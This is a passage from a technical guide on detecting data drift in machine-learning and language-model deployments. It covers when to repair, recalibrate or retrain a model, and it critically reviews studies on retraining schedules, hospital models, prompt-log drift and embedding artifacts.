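The other label-free methods fail too, because they all depend on the same unchanged inputs. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the model still works.

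Labeling a small sample would expose the problem. If a doctor applied the new definition to 50 randomly chosen patients from the 200 the model classified as having sepsis, about 22 or 23 would meet it, compared with the 45 that the model's confidence implies.

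## Deciding whether to retrain

Retraining is one of several responses to drift, and it can make matters worse if the cause is a fault in the data. The table matches each response to a diagnosis.

| What the investigation finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The pipeline records wrong, missing or outdated values | Repair the pipeline |
| Some answers have become more common, but the inputs typical of each answer look the same | Recalibrate the model's probabilities |
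| Familiar kinds of input arrive in new proportions, and accuracy has fallen | Reweight the old training data |
| A new kind of input has appeared, and the team has few labels for it | Restrict the model's use and collect labels |
| The problem began with a new version of the model | Roll back to the previous version |
| The change is harmless or likely to pass soon | Wait and keep checking |
| The correct answers for familiar inputs have changed, or the team now has enough labels for the new inputs | Retrain |

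Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, describe a fault that needs repair. They exported the same eye scan in three file formats, with only slight differences in the pixels. A model that outlines parts of the eye got one version right but made errors on the other two. The simplest remedy is to export every scan in the format used for training.

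Recalibration changes a model's probabilities but not how it ranks inputs. In the earlier pneumonia example, the share of patients with the disease rose from 0.1% to 5%, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 53. Multiplying the odds in the model's old estimate for a coughing patient by the same factor raises the estimate from 0.8% to the correct 30% without retraining.

Reweighting means refitting the model to the old labelled data, with more weight on the kinds of cases that have become more common. It needs no new labels, but the old data must contain enough of those cases. If a group made up 20 of the 10,000 patients in the old data and now makes up a fifth of patients, those 20 people would largely determine how the model treats the whole group.

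Waiting is reasonable when a short event, such as a public holiday, explains the change. A model retrained on holiday data would be out of date within days.

### Telling a changed population from a broken pipeline

The same shift in the inputs can come from a changed population or a faulty pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, published in October 2026, illustrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If people listen to less music, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the pipeline fails to match users with their listening records and enters zeros instead, recorded activity also falls, but the users are no more likely to leave than before.

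Retraining on the faulty records would harm the model. Suppose 10% of users are truly inactive and half of them leave, compared with 5% of active users. The fault records zero activity for half of the active users. Only about 13% of all users recorded as inactive now leave, so a retrained model would predict a 13% risk for them. After engineers repaired the fault, the model would still predict 13% for truly inactive users, whose actual risk is 50%.

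The paper proposes a way to estimate how much a repair would help before current labels arrive:

1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as whether each user matched a profile, to measure how often the fault occurs.
2. Copy the fault into labelled historical data at the same rate.
3. Weight the historical cases to match the current population, using only features that the fault does not affect.
4. Run the model with and without the fault. The difference in performance is the estimated gain from repairing it.

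Assuming the wrong cause of a shift can be worse than assuming no change. In one test, the researchers estimated the streaming model's F1 score under two kinds of shift, a change in listening habits and a failure in the matching. A method that assumes a changed population was off by 0.01 for the first shift and 0.16 for the second. A method that assumes faulty recording was off by 0.41 and 0.05, respectively. Using the historical F1 score, which assumes no change, gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09.

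The researchers also simulated twelve weeks of deployment with five faults and a 37-day delay before labels arrived. In week 6, the pipeline failed to match a substantial share of users with their profiles, but repairing this would have gained little. An error in how payment methods were coded mattered more. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would even have lowered the F1 score, so the size of a fault is a poor guide to which fault to repair first.

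The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. Real faults may be harder to handle, because the researchers introduced the test faults themselves and, in their main experiments, gave the method information about which ones were present.

Katz (2026) suggests a simpler check in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. A team trains a small "shadow" model on recent data and compares it with the deployed one. If both do badly, the features, labels or pipeline may be at fault. If the shadow model does much better, the world has probably changed. The check can miss a consistent fault. For example, if a payment system starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, a shadow model trained on the new amounts will do well even though the pipeline is broken. The team should therefore still check the pipeline first.

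### When retraining is worth its cost

Katz compares the deployed model with an ideal one that updates its beliefs after every new case. The deployed model's beliefs stay frozen between training runs, and Katz calls the gap between the two "learning debt". Retraining removes the debt but costs money, which leads to a simple rule. Retrain when

$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of staying stale}}$$

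Suppose retraining costs $20,000 whether or not the shift is real. Keeping the current model would lose $100,000 before the next scheduled update if the shift is real, and nothing otherwise. If $P$ is the probability that the shift is real, keeping the model has an expected cost of $P$ × $100,000, so retraining is cheaper when $P$ is above 0.2.

The cost of keeping a stale model should include only the losses that retraining would prevent. If retraining would prevent only 60% of the $100,000 loss, the threshold rises to 20,000/60,000, or 0.33.

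The probability in the rule is not one minus the p-value. Suppose harmful shifts begin in 2% of weeks, and a weekly test detects 90% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate. After an alarm, the probability of a harmful shift is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

This is above 0.2, so the rule favours retraining. If harmful shifts begin in only 1% of weeks, the probability after an alarm is about 0.15, so the rule favours keeping the model. Katz therefore recommends assuming a higher probability of harmful shifts around events such as product launches and price changes.

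The costs are usually rough guesses, so Katz suggests halving and doubling them to see whether the decision changes. In this example, halving or doubling one cost moves the threshold to 0.1 or 0.4. The probability of 0.27 lies between these thresholds, so the decision depends on the cost estimate.

A team in this position can often do better by labelling some recent cases first. If $2,000 of labels would settle whether the shift is harmful, the expected cost is $2,000 plus a 27% chance of paying $20,000 to retrain, or $7,400 in total. Retraining at once costs $20,000, and keeping the model costs $27,000 on average. Labelling first is no longer the best option if the losses while waiting for labels exceed the savings.

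Katz's article contains no experiments. The rule follows from the assumed costs, but Katz does not test how well teams can estimate the probability of a shift.

### Forecasting what retraining would gain

Katz's rule treats retraining as a single decision, but a team makes this decision again and again. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, describe the trade-off over many periods with one ratio:

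$$\alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of retraining, $e$ the cost of an error and $N$ the number of predictions per period. If retraining costs $5,000, an error costs $10 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month, α is 5,000/100,000, or 0.05. Retraining then costs as much as a rise of five percentage points in the error rate for one month.

If retraining raises accuracy by one percentage point, it prevents 100 errors and saves $1,000 a month, so it recovers its $5,000 cost in five months. But if the gain halves every month, the total saving never reaches $2,000 and retraining never pays for itself. The decision therefore depends on how long the new model's advantage will last.

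Regol and colleagues forecast this from past models:

1. Train a model on each past period and measure its error rate on later periods. In their main experiments, this gave 21 results.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and the latest change in the features' averages.
3. Forecast the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including the uncertainty in each forecast.
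4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

Using the 95th percentile makes the method cautious because the method then compares bad outcomes instead of typical ones. In a separate test, this led to lower costs than using the median on five of six datasets.

The team compared the forecaster with three kinds of drift detector, including ADWIN, and with CARA, an earlier cost-aware method from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). The table shows average results for predicting, over eight periods, whether electricity prices will rise or fall. The total cost is α times the number of retrains, plus the sum of the error rates. The last row shows the best possible schedule, which requires knowing the future.

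| Method | Retrains, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrains, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecaster | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN does not use α, so it retrained equally often at both retraining costs. It did better than CARA when the cost was low and worse when it was high. The forecaster adapted to both costs, but when α was 0.1 it still retrained much less often than the best schedule.

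Across a range of values for α, the forecaster had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. The abstract states that it consistently outperformed the other methods on all seven, but CARA was better at predicting flight delays, by a small but statistically significant margin. Some of the forecaster's wins were tiny, such as on restaurant and hotel reviews, where it scored 0.1293 and CARA scored 0.1294. The largest gain was on wildlife photographs, where the forecaster scored 3.05 and the next-best method 3.74, but the team ran only three trials on that dataset.

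The forecaster needs labels from every period, so long delays in getting them would weaken it. It also assumes that past performance trends will continue. On a dataset of game reviews, when retraining took few resources, it retrained about as often as the best schedule but at the wrong times, and it did worse than methods that retrained more often.

### Schedules, triggers and cost-aware rules

CARA estimates how much performance the current model has lost on the inputs that users send. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of a company that predicts house prices. If studio flat prices change but customers ask only about mansions, retraining would do little to help those customers. CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on labelled cases that resemble recent requests.

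CARA has three versions. One retrains when the estimated loss in the current batch passes a threshold, another when the accumulated loss does, and the third at a fixed interval. Each version chooses its threshold or interval by replaying historical data and finding the value with the lowest total cost.

The table shows accuracy and the average number of retrains on three real datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

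| Method | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 64%, 0 retrains | 54%, 0 retrains | 53%, 0 retrains |
| CARA, threshold | 68%, 2.4 retrains | 60%, 27.7 retrains | 66%, 16.6 retrains |
| CARA, fixed interval | 70%, 7.8 retrains | 60%, 24.4 retrains | 67%, 17.1 retrains |
| ADWIN | 72%, 20.0 retrains | 62%, 24.0 retrains | 80%, 43.2 retrains |

In these averages, the drift detector ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets, and on flight delays it also retrained less often than CARA's threshold version. The averages do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that CARA is more accurate than drift detectors and retrains less often.

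CARA did better than ADWIN on total cost. The total for its threshold version was 6% to 26% above that of the best possible schedule, compared with 74% to 286% for ADWIN. Part of this advantage is real, because CARA, unlike ADWIN, retrains less often when retraining is expensive. But the total also includes lost performance as estimated by CARA, rather than the model's actual errors, and this favours CARA because it minimises that estimate.

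A much simpler rule, which retrains whenever the estimated loss in the current batch exceeds the cost of retraining, came close to CARA and cost 9% to 26% more than the best schedule. The fixed interval did best on flight delays, where it cost 5% more than the best schedule, but it cost 64% more on electricity prices. A fixed interval can therefore work well if the team chooses it from its own data and the drift is fairly regular.

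In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared update schedules with a drift-triggered policy on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict defaults and updated it yearly until 2018. The triggered policy did nothing when the inputs had changed little and retrained the model after severe drift. After moderate drift, it recalibrated the model if the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, was high.

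| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Each retraining costs 5 arbitrary units and each recalibration costs 1. Yearly recalibration improved the probabilities but not the AUROC. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, and achieved over 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost.

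This is only weak evidence that the trigger fired at a good time to retrain. Rahman and Tabassum set the trigger's drift thresholds on the same nine years of data they used to evaluate it, and they did not compare it with retraining once on a fixed date. The result may mainly show that a single update recovers much of the lost performance. Whether the last 0.02 of AUROC is worth another 33 units depends on what a lender loses from each wrong decision.

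Neither scheduled nor triggered retraining is clearly better, so it makes sense to use both. A team can choose the retraining interval by replaying past data, then investigate any drift alarms that occur between scheduled updates.

### Drift-triggered updating at seven hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested drift-triggered updating on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that included the first wave of COVID-19. To detect drift, they ran MMD on the model's outputs over a moving 14-day window. This test needed no labels, but they did need labels to update the model.

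Updates triggered by drift gave better results than updates at fixed intervals. The best settings updated the model every 120 days, used the previous 60 days of data and required a p-value below 0.01. The fixed schedules updated it every 7 to 60 days, so part of the improvement may come from updating less often rather than at better times. The team also appears to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months used for the comparison, which would make the results look better than they would be in future use.

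The article's full text reports that updating the model when drift was detected raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007). This gain is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, yet elsewhere the article gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model on patients with different diagnoses.

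Other evidence also points to a much smaller effect. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, and its AUROC fell only from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The 0.44 is therefore probably a misprint. A gain of 0.044 would fit the other numbers, but nothing in the article confirms it. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but the 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

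### Choosing the data for retraining

Flagged inputs are a good place to start labelling because they often contain what the model has not yet learned. Someone should first remove faulty inputs, such as blank scans. The team also needs to label some randomly chosen inputs, since a training set made up mostly of flagged cases misrepresents how common each answer is.

Suppose 30% of flagged X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 5% of the rest. A model trained on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged X-rays will tend to overestimate the risk of pneumonia unless the hospital weights each group by its share of all X-rays, as it would when estimating an error rate. Subasri and colleagues also found that updating a model on all patients worked better than updating it only on those whose outcome it had predicted correctly or only on those it had predicted would die.

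The deployed model can supply labels when human ones are scarce. In a project described by Ong and colleagues, a model that outlines layers of the retina did badly on images from an older device. The team trained a new model using the original model's outputs as labels, and altered the images during training to make the new model rely less on details specific to one device. In the example they show, the new model's outlines were accurate. But the new model can learn the old one's errors, so a team still needs some human labels to test it.

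Including old data in retraining helps to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. Ong and colleagues faced this risk in retraining a model that had learned from healthy eyes and failed on eyes with macular degeneration. It had to learn the diseased anatomy and still outline healthy eyes correctly. In the Toronto study, fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals steadily worsened results at academic hospitals.

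How much old data to keep depends on the kind of shift. Old cases remain useful after covariate shift, but concept shift makes some of their labels wrong, so a hospital that adopts a stricter definition of sepsis should relabel its old charts or leave them out. Recent data alone may lack rare cases and other seasons. For example, the 60-day window that worked best in Toronto would contain no winter data if the model were updated in September.

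Gradual contamination is harder to notice because it can enter both the training data and the reference sample. Suppose a failing scanner produces slightly darker images each month, and a hospital adds each month's images to its training data and makes them the new reference. As with any rolling reference, the monthly tests will probably miss such a slow change. After a year, the model and the monitor both treat dark images as normal. If someone then repairs the scanner, the correct images will trigger an alarm, and the model may do worse on them.

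Wrong labels can spread in the same way. If nobody reports a fraudulent payment, the bank eventually records it as legitimate. The next model learns that similar payments are safe, and the new reference makes them look ordinary. Criminals can exploit this by changing their behaviour slowly.

The best protection is a fixed set of carefully checked cases that never enters the training data. The team can test each new model on these cases. It can also compare each new training set with them, which would reveal the full year's change in brightness. Recording the scanner, software version and date for every input lets the team remove the affected cases if it later discovers a fault.

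### Testing and releasing the new model

A new model should perform better than the current one on recent labelled cases that are newer than its training data. It should also pass a regression test, which checks that it still handles older cases correctly. The team should compare the two models separately for each major patient group, since overall accuracy can hide a drop in one group.

Comparing the models on the same cases makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose the current model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 920. Treating these as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.12. But if the models disagree on 60 cases, and the new one is right on 40 of them, testing only those 60 gives a p-value of about 0.01. The other 940 cases don't show which model is better, so leaving them out removes much of the noise.

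The new model can then run alongside the current one without affecting decisions, and later handle a small share of real cases. This can reveal problems that tests on historical data miss, such as features that arrive late in the live system. Before release, the team should decide which results would trigger a rollback, such as a rise of three percentage points in the error rate for any major group.

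Rolling back to an old model requires restoring its feature code, calibration, cut-offs and reference sample along with the model file. Otherwise the old model may receive features in a format it cannot process, or the monitor may compare its outputs with those of the new model.

Once the new model has passed its tests, the team should draw new reference and calibration samples from recent held-out inputs, recompute any embeddings or outputs with the new model and restart any running totals. Resetting the reference earlier would silence the alarm while the old model was still in use.

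In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a significant update. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain updates in advance, as part of its review of the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should contain:

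- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The maker of an X-ray model could, for example, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it still detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a fixed test set. An update that followed the plan would not need a new submission. The plan would not cover extending a model for adults to children, because that changes the device's intended use.

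## Monitoring the prompts sent to language models

An assistant built on a language model has no fixed list of input columns. One user asks for a spreadsheet formula, and the next pastes in a 40-page contract. Often there is no single correct answer to check the response against. The same model handles every task, so average quality can hide a failure on one of them. Many operators also use a model that another company hosts, so they can't retrain it and may not know when it changes.

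### Grouping prompts by task

The basic procedure applies the clustering methods from earlier sections to text:

1. Embed every prompt in the reference sample and sort the embeddings into groups by topic or task.
2. Assign each live prompt to its nearest group, keeping the groups fixed.
3. Compare each group's share of the live window with its share of the reference sample.
4. Score each prompt by its distance from the nearest group, and collect those beyond a cut-off.

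Refitting the groups every week would make the shares hard to compare, because the same prompt could land in a different group each time.

Suppose 95% of the prompts to a company's assistant are about expenses and 5% ask for contract summaries. The legal department then starts using it, and the share asking for contract summaries rises to 30%. No single prompt is unusual, as with the hospital's extra chest X-rays, but the PSI is about 0.52.

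Distant prompts need a milder response than unusual X-rays do. People often ask language models for rare things, and the model may handle them well, so checking whether the distant prompts form a new group is better than blocking each one. Setting cut-offs also requires many real prompts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each prompt sent to an agent with examples of wanted and unwanted requests. Its cut-offs were set on 100 synthetic prompts, half of them ordinary. Even if none of the 50 ordinary prompts triggers an alert, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%, or 600 false alerts in 10,000 ordinary prompts.

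Anthropic's Clio groups conversations at scale (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then embeds the descriptions, groups them with k-means, has a model name each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Real chats are probably harder to sort, because the synthetic ones came from a tidy list of categories. The test also did not measure how well Clio detects change.

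To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, a new use that appeared in only 30 conversations would not show up. But grouping can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in a single conversation. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines.

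Drift monitors can use labels instead of embeddings. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses because its staff cannot read users' prompts. ProxyDrift labels each prompt with 21 properties. A language model assigns 17 of them, such as intent and formality, and software measures the other four, including length and language. An alarm then identifies which property changed, but it cannot identify one outside the 21.

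### Drift in real prompt logs

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the most direct study of prompt drift measured with embeddings. It divides 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI models, by time, type of user and region. It then compares samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two sets of embeddings that is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones.

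They also fine-tuned three small language models on prompts and responses from one part of the log and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a matched model trained on data that included the tested period, user group or region.

| Difference between the samples | MAUVE | Lost to matched model | Beat matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.96 | – | – |
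| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The prompts clearly differed by more than chance. But MAUVE was a poor guide to harm across the three comparisons, since user groups differed slightly less than time periods but had twice the loss rate. This may be partly because the two models in each time comparison shared much of their training data. Repeated templates may also have helped the matched models in the other comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but a prompt that a user sends hundreds of times with one word changed could still appear in both the training and test data. The results are also weak evidence about a large hosted model that nobody has fine-tuned on such logs.

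WildChat is also an unusual log. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. In the Copilot data, what people wanted drifted substantially between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

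Most of that drift came from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 people and found that individuals changed their habits very little. A monitor that tracks new and returning users separately can show which group the drift comes from. Guidance may help if it comes from new users, while a change among established users may mean that the product has stopped meeting a need.

### Length, language and templates

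The embeddings can shift even when people are asking for the same things, for example because their prompts have become longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and measured their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. With the model DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 for the first ten words to 0.968 for the first 150. With BGE, a model designed to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

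This effect had misled an earlier study by Liu, which reported that conservatives' comments had become more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, they still got 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. The same check works for prompt drift:

1. For each live prompt, draw a random reference prompt of similar length.
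2. Measure the distance between this length-matched sample and the full reference sample.
3. Compare it with the distance between the live window and the reference sample.

If the first distance is 0.08 and the second is 0.10, length could account for most of the shift that raised the alarm. Comparing prompts of similar length then shows whether anything else has changed. Liu and Shu also recommend repeating the analysis with several embedding models. They warn against the common correction of subtracting the average embedding and rescaling the results. In data from an experiment on short stories, this correction reversed a real effect with all three embedding models.

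*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that long texts look alike because averaging blends their many different meanings, so length itself may not be the cause. The length-matched check is useful either way, but longer prompts may still matter to the operator because they cost more to process.

Language can dominate the groups in a similar way. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) ran k-means on embeddings of Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian, and the resulting groups were essentially the three languages. With the differences between those groups removed, 97% of searches found a text's translation among the ten nearest results, up from 49%. With such embeddings, a rise in German-speaking users would look like a new topic.

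Other embedding models can group texts from different languages together. In *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026), most of the broad topics found with BGE-M3 contained several languages. An operator can count the languages in each group to see whether the model separates them, then test for drift within each language. The operator also needs to check length, because a translation is often longer or shorter than the original. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) found that the ratio of lengths explained 33% of the variation in similarity between English sentences and their German translations.

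One person's script can cause apparent drift by sending the same template thousands of times. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a template whenever at least 100 conversations had the same first 500 characters. Templates made up 39% of the full WildChat log, and the ten most common made up over 15%. A single script starting or stopping could therefore move a group's share by several percentage points. Operators can count each template once and recompute the shares to see how much of the change remains. They should also leave their own standing instructions out of the embedded text, because rewording those instructions would shift every prompt's embedding at once.

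### Replacing the embedding model

After changing the embedding model, the operator needs to re-embed the reference prompts, refit the groups and reset the cut-offs. Otherwise the comparison will almost certainly raise an alarm. The operator can check whether the prompts themselves have changed by running both models on the same week of prompts. The prompts have not changed if the old model shows no drift and the new model shows drift only when its embeddings are compared with the old ones.

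Re-embedding requires the original text, which privacy rules may have forced the operator to delete. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes a possible alternative, a small function that converts new embeddings into the old model's format. An operator can train it on recent prompts embedded with both models. In search tests, it recovered 95% to 99% of the results that full re-embedding would have found. But Vejendla built it for search, and even small conversion errors could trigger a sensitive drift test, so the operator should first try it on prompts known not to have drifted.

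Using a language model to label prompts creates the same problem. If Microsoft replaced the model behind ProxyDrift's labels, the share of prompts labeled "formal" might change even if people wrote the same way as before.

### Changes made by the provider

Quality can also drop because the provider has updated the model, its safety filters or the way it routes requests. Monitoring prompts cannot detect these changes, but the operator can send a fixed set of test prompts every day and compare the answers. If those answers change while live prompts stay the same, the provider's system is the more likely cause.

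*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same political items twice a day. After 25 days, the scores for a quarter of the presidential actions had moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points for most models, and by more than 1.15 for Mistral, whose provider had changed its system. Some of the movement may reflect news, because the chatbots could search the web in the weeks before the midterm elections. The order of the questions also varied from day to day.

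Fixed prompts therefore work best with web search switched off and when sent in the same order each time. Repeating each prompt on the same day shows how much the answers vary by chance. The operator can also embed a few fixed texts daily to detect unannounced changes to a hosted embedding model.

### Tool results and retrieved documents

An agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps, reads much more than the user's prompt. An agent that books flights might receive a 20-word request, 50 flight listings and three pages of airline rules. If the flight-search tool starts returning times in a different time zone, the agent may book the wrong connection even though users' requests haven't changed.

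Each source of text in the prompt needs its own reference sample, because if everything were embedded together, the long documents would hide changes in the short request. Tool results often have fixed fields, so schema checks can catch many faults before anything is embedded. Tool results can also change when the agent switches to a new model, because the new model may search for different things. Sending the same few queries to each tool over time helps show whether the tool itself has changed.

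The web pages that agents draw on can drift considerably. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tracked the average embedding of web documents by year in collections used to train language models. Within a single collection, the average moved about as far over the years as the distance between two different collections in 2013. Comparing drift with a known distance makes it easier to interpret. The study did not examine documents retrieved by agents, so it shows only that the material they retrieve from can shift.

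In their review, Naveed and colleagues recommend checking retrieval separately from the answer, because a poor answer may result from missing documents or from the model misusing good ones. They also note that a system can make unnecessary tool calls or take an unsafe step and still give a correct final answer. Most of the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from company material and vendors' claims, so operators should test a product's detection claims on their own logs.

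### Responding without retraining

Operators who cannot retrain a model can still change how they test and use it. The best place to start is the evaluation set, the prompts used to measure quality. At Microsoft, an old hand-written set for Excel tasks scored 0.284 for alignment with live prompts, while a synthetic set generated to match a week of live traffic scored 0.917. A score of 1 means the labels have the same distribution, and 0 means they match no better than after shuffling the shares at random.

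The Excel assistant's accuracy rating, which a language model assigned on a five-point scale, fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the new one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but synthetic prompts can also be harder for reasons unrelated to real use. The new set's alignment score is also high partly because the team generated the set from the same distributions that the score compares.

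Some mismatch between safety tests and everyday traffic is intentional, because the tests should contain more attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real prompts. The average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 within the collections but about 0.06 between them and the real prompts. It would be better to compare the collections with real attacks, but the researchers knew of no large public dataset of those.

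Reweighting existing test results can be enough when only the mix of tasks has changed. Suppose the company's assistant answers 90% of expense questions well but only 60% of contract requests. Its overall score was 88.5% when contract requests made up 5% of prompts, and it is 81% now that they make up 30%. If a stronger model handles 85% of contract requests well, sending only contract requests to it restores the overall score to 88.5%. The average cost per prompt would rise from one cent to 2.2 cents, compared with five cents if the stronger model handled every prompt.

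The right fix depends on how the prompts have changed. Questions about a new product may require new documents for retrieval, and a new kind of task may need clearer instructions. If a growing share of users write in Polish, the operator can compare models on Polish prompts and switch if another does better. Each fix needs a regression test, as a retrained model does.

Levit and colleagues describe one such fix in Microsoft Copilot. Users seemed less satisfied with answers that depended on a spreadsheet's formulas, filters, charts or formatting, although none of the four differences was significant at the 5% level. The team found that Copilot was dropping some of this information to shorten the model's input, and restored much of it. They then rechecked 20 earlier failures, five of each kind, and eight now had satisfactory answers. The sample is small, and some answers might have improved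 on a second attempt anyway. Running the old and new formats several times on the same questions, including ones Copilot had previously answered well, would give a fairer test.
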